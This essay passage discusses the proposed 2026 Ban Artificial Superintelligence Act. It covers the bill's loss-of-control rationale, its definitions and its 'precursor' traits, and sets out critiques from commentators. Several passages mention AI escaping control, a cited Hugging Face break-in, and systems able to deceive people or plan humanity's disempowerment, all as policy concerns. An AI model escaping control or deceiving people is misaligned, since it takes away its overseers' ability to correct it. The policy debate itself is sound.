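The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends much more heavily on the hypothesis. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

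The sponsors' main reason for the bill is loss of control. Casar said Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control", and Sanders's office cited at length the Hugging Face break-in, a milder loss of control than the one the bill is meant to prevent. Sanders also has concerns that don't depend on the hypothesis, including pandemics and damage to democracy and the financial system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A pause followed by government review might help with those dangers even if no AI ever escaped control.

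Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Scholz was not speaking for the company.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Bostrom's. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Cappelletti, the bill itself covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Bostrom's definition requires a much greater lead over humans, and the Singapore Consensus likewise reserves the term for AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. The bill also covers any system able to plan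 and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That part fits the hypothesis better, because it concerns the abilities that would make a system hard to control.

The bill would also ban any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to deceive people and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems companies are using now, because by the sponsors' own account today's models can already automate research.

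Supporters could reply that this is intentional, because a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would be useless if nobody could undo its escape. But "could lead to" is a claim about possibility, like the conclusion of Vold and Harris's argument, and almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. A ban this broad needs evidence that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify giving up the technology's benefits.

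Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence should be permanent. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and supports a new agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing it. An earlier draft bill on data centres from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition that could end once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe, along with strong public support. A conditional ban suits an uncertain hypothesis better than a permanent one, because researchers may learn to control superintelligent systems.

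In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would target the intelligence explosion rather than superintelligence. Schlangen points out that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A narrower law would have to specify how much AI may help with AI research, and METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside a single company to estimate how much AI was already helping there.
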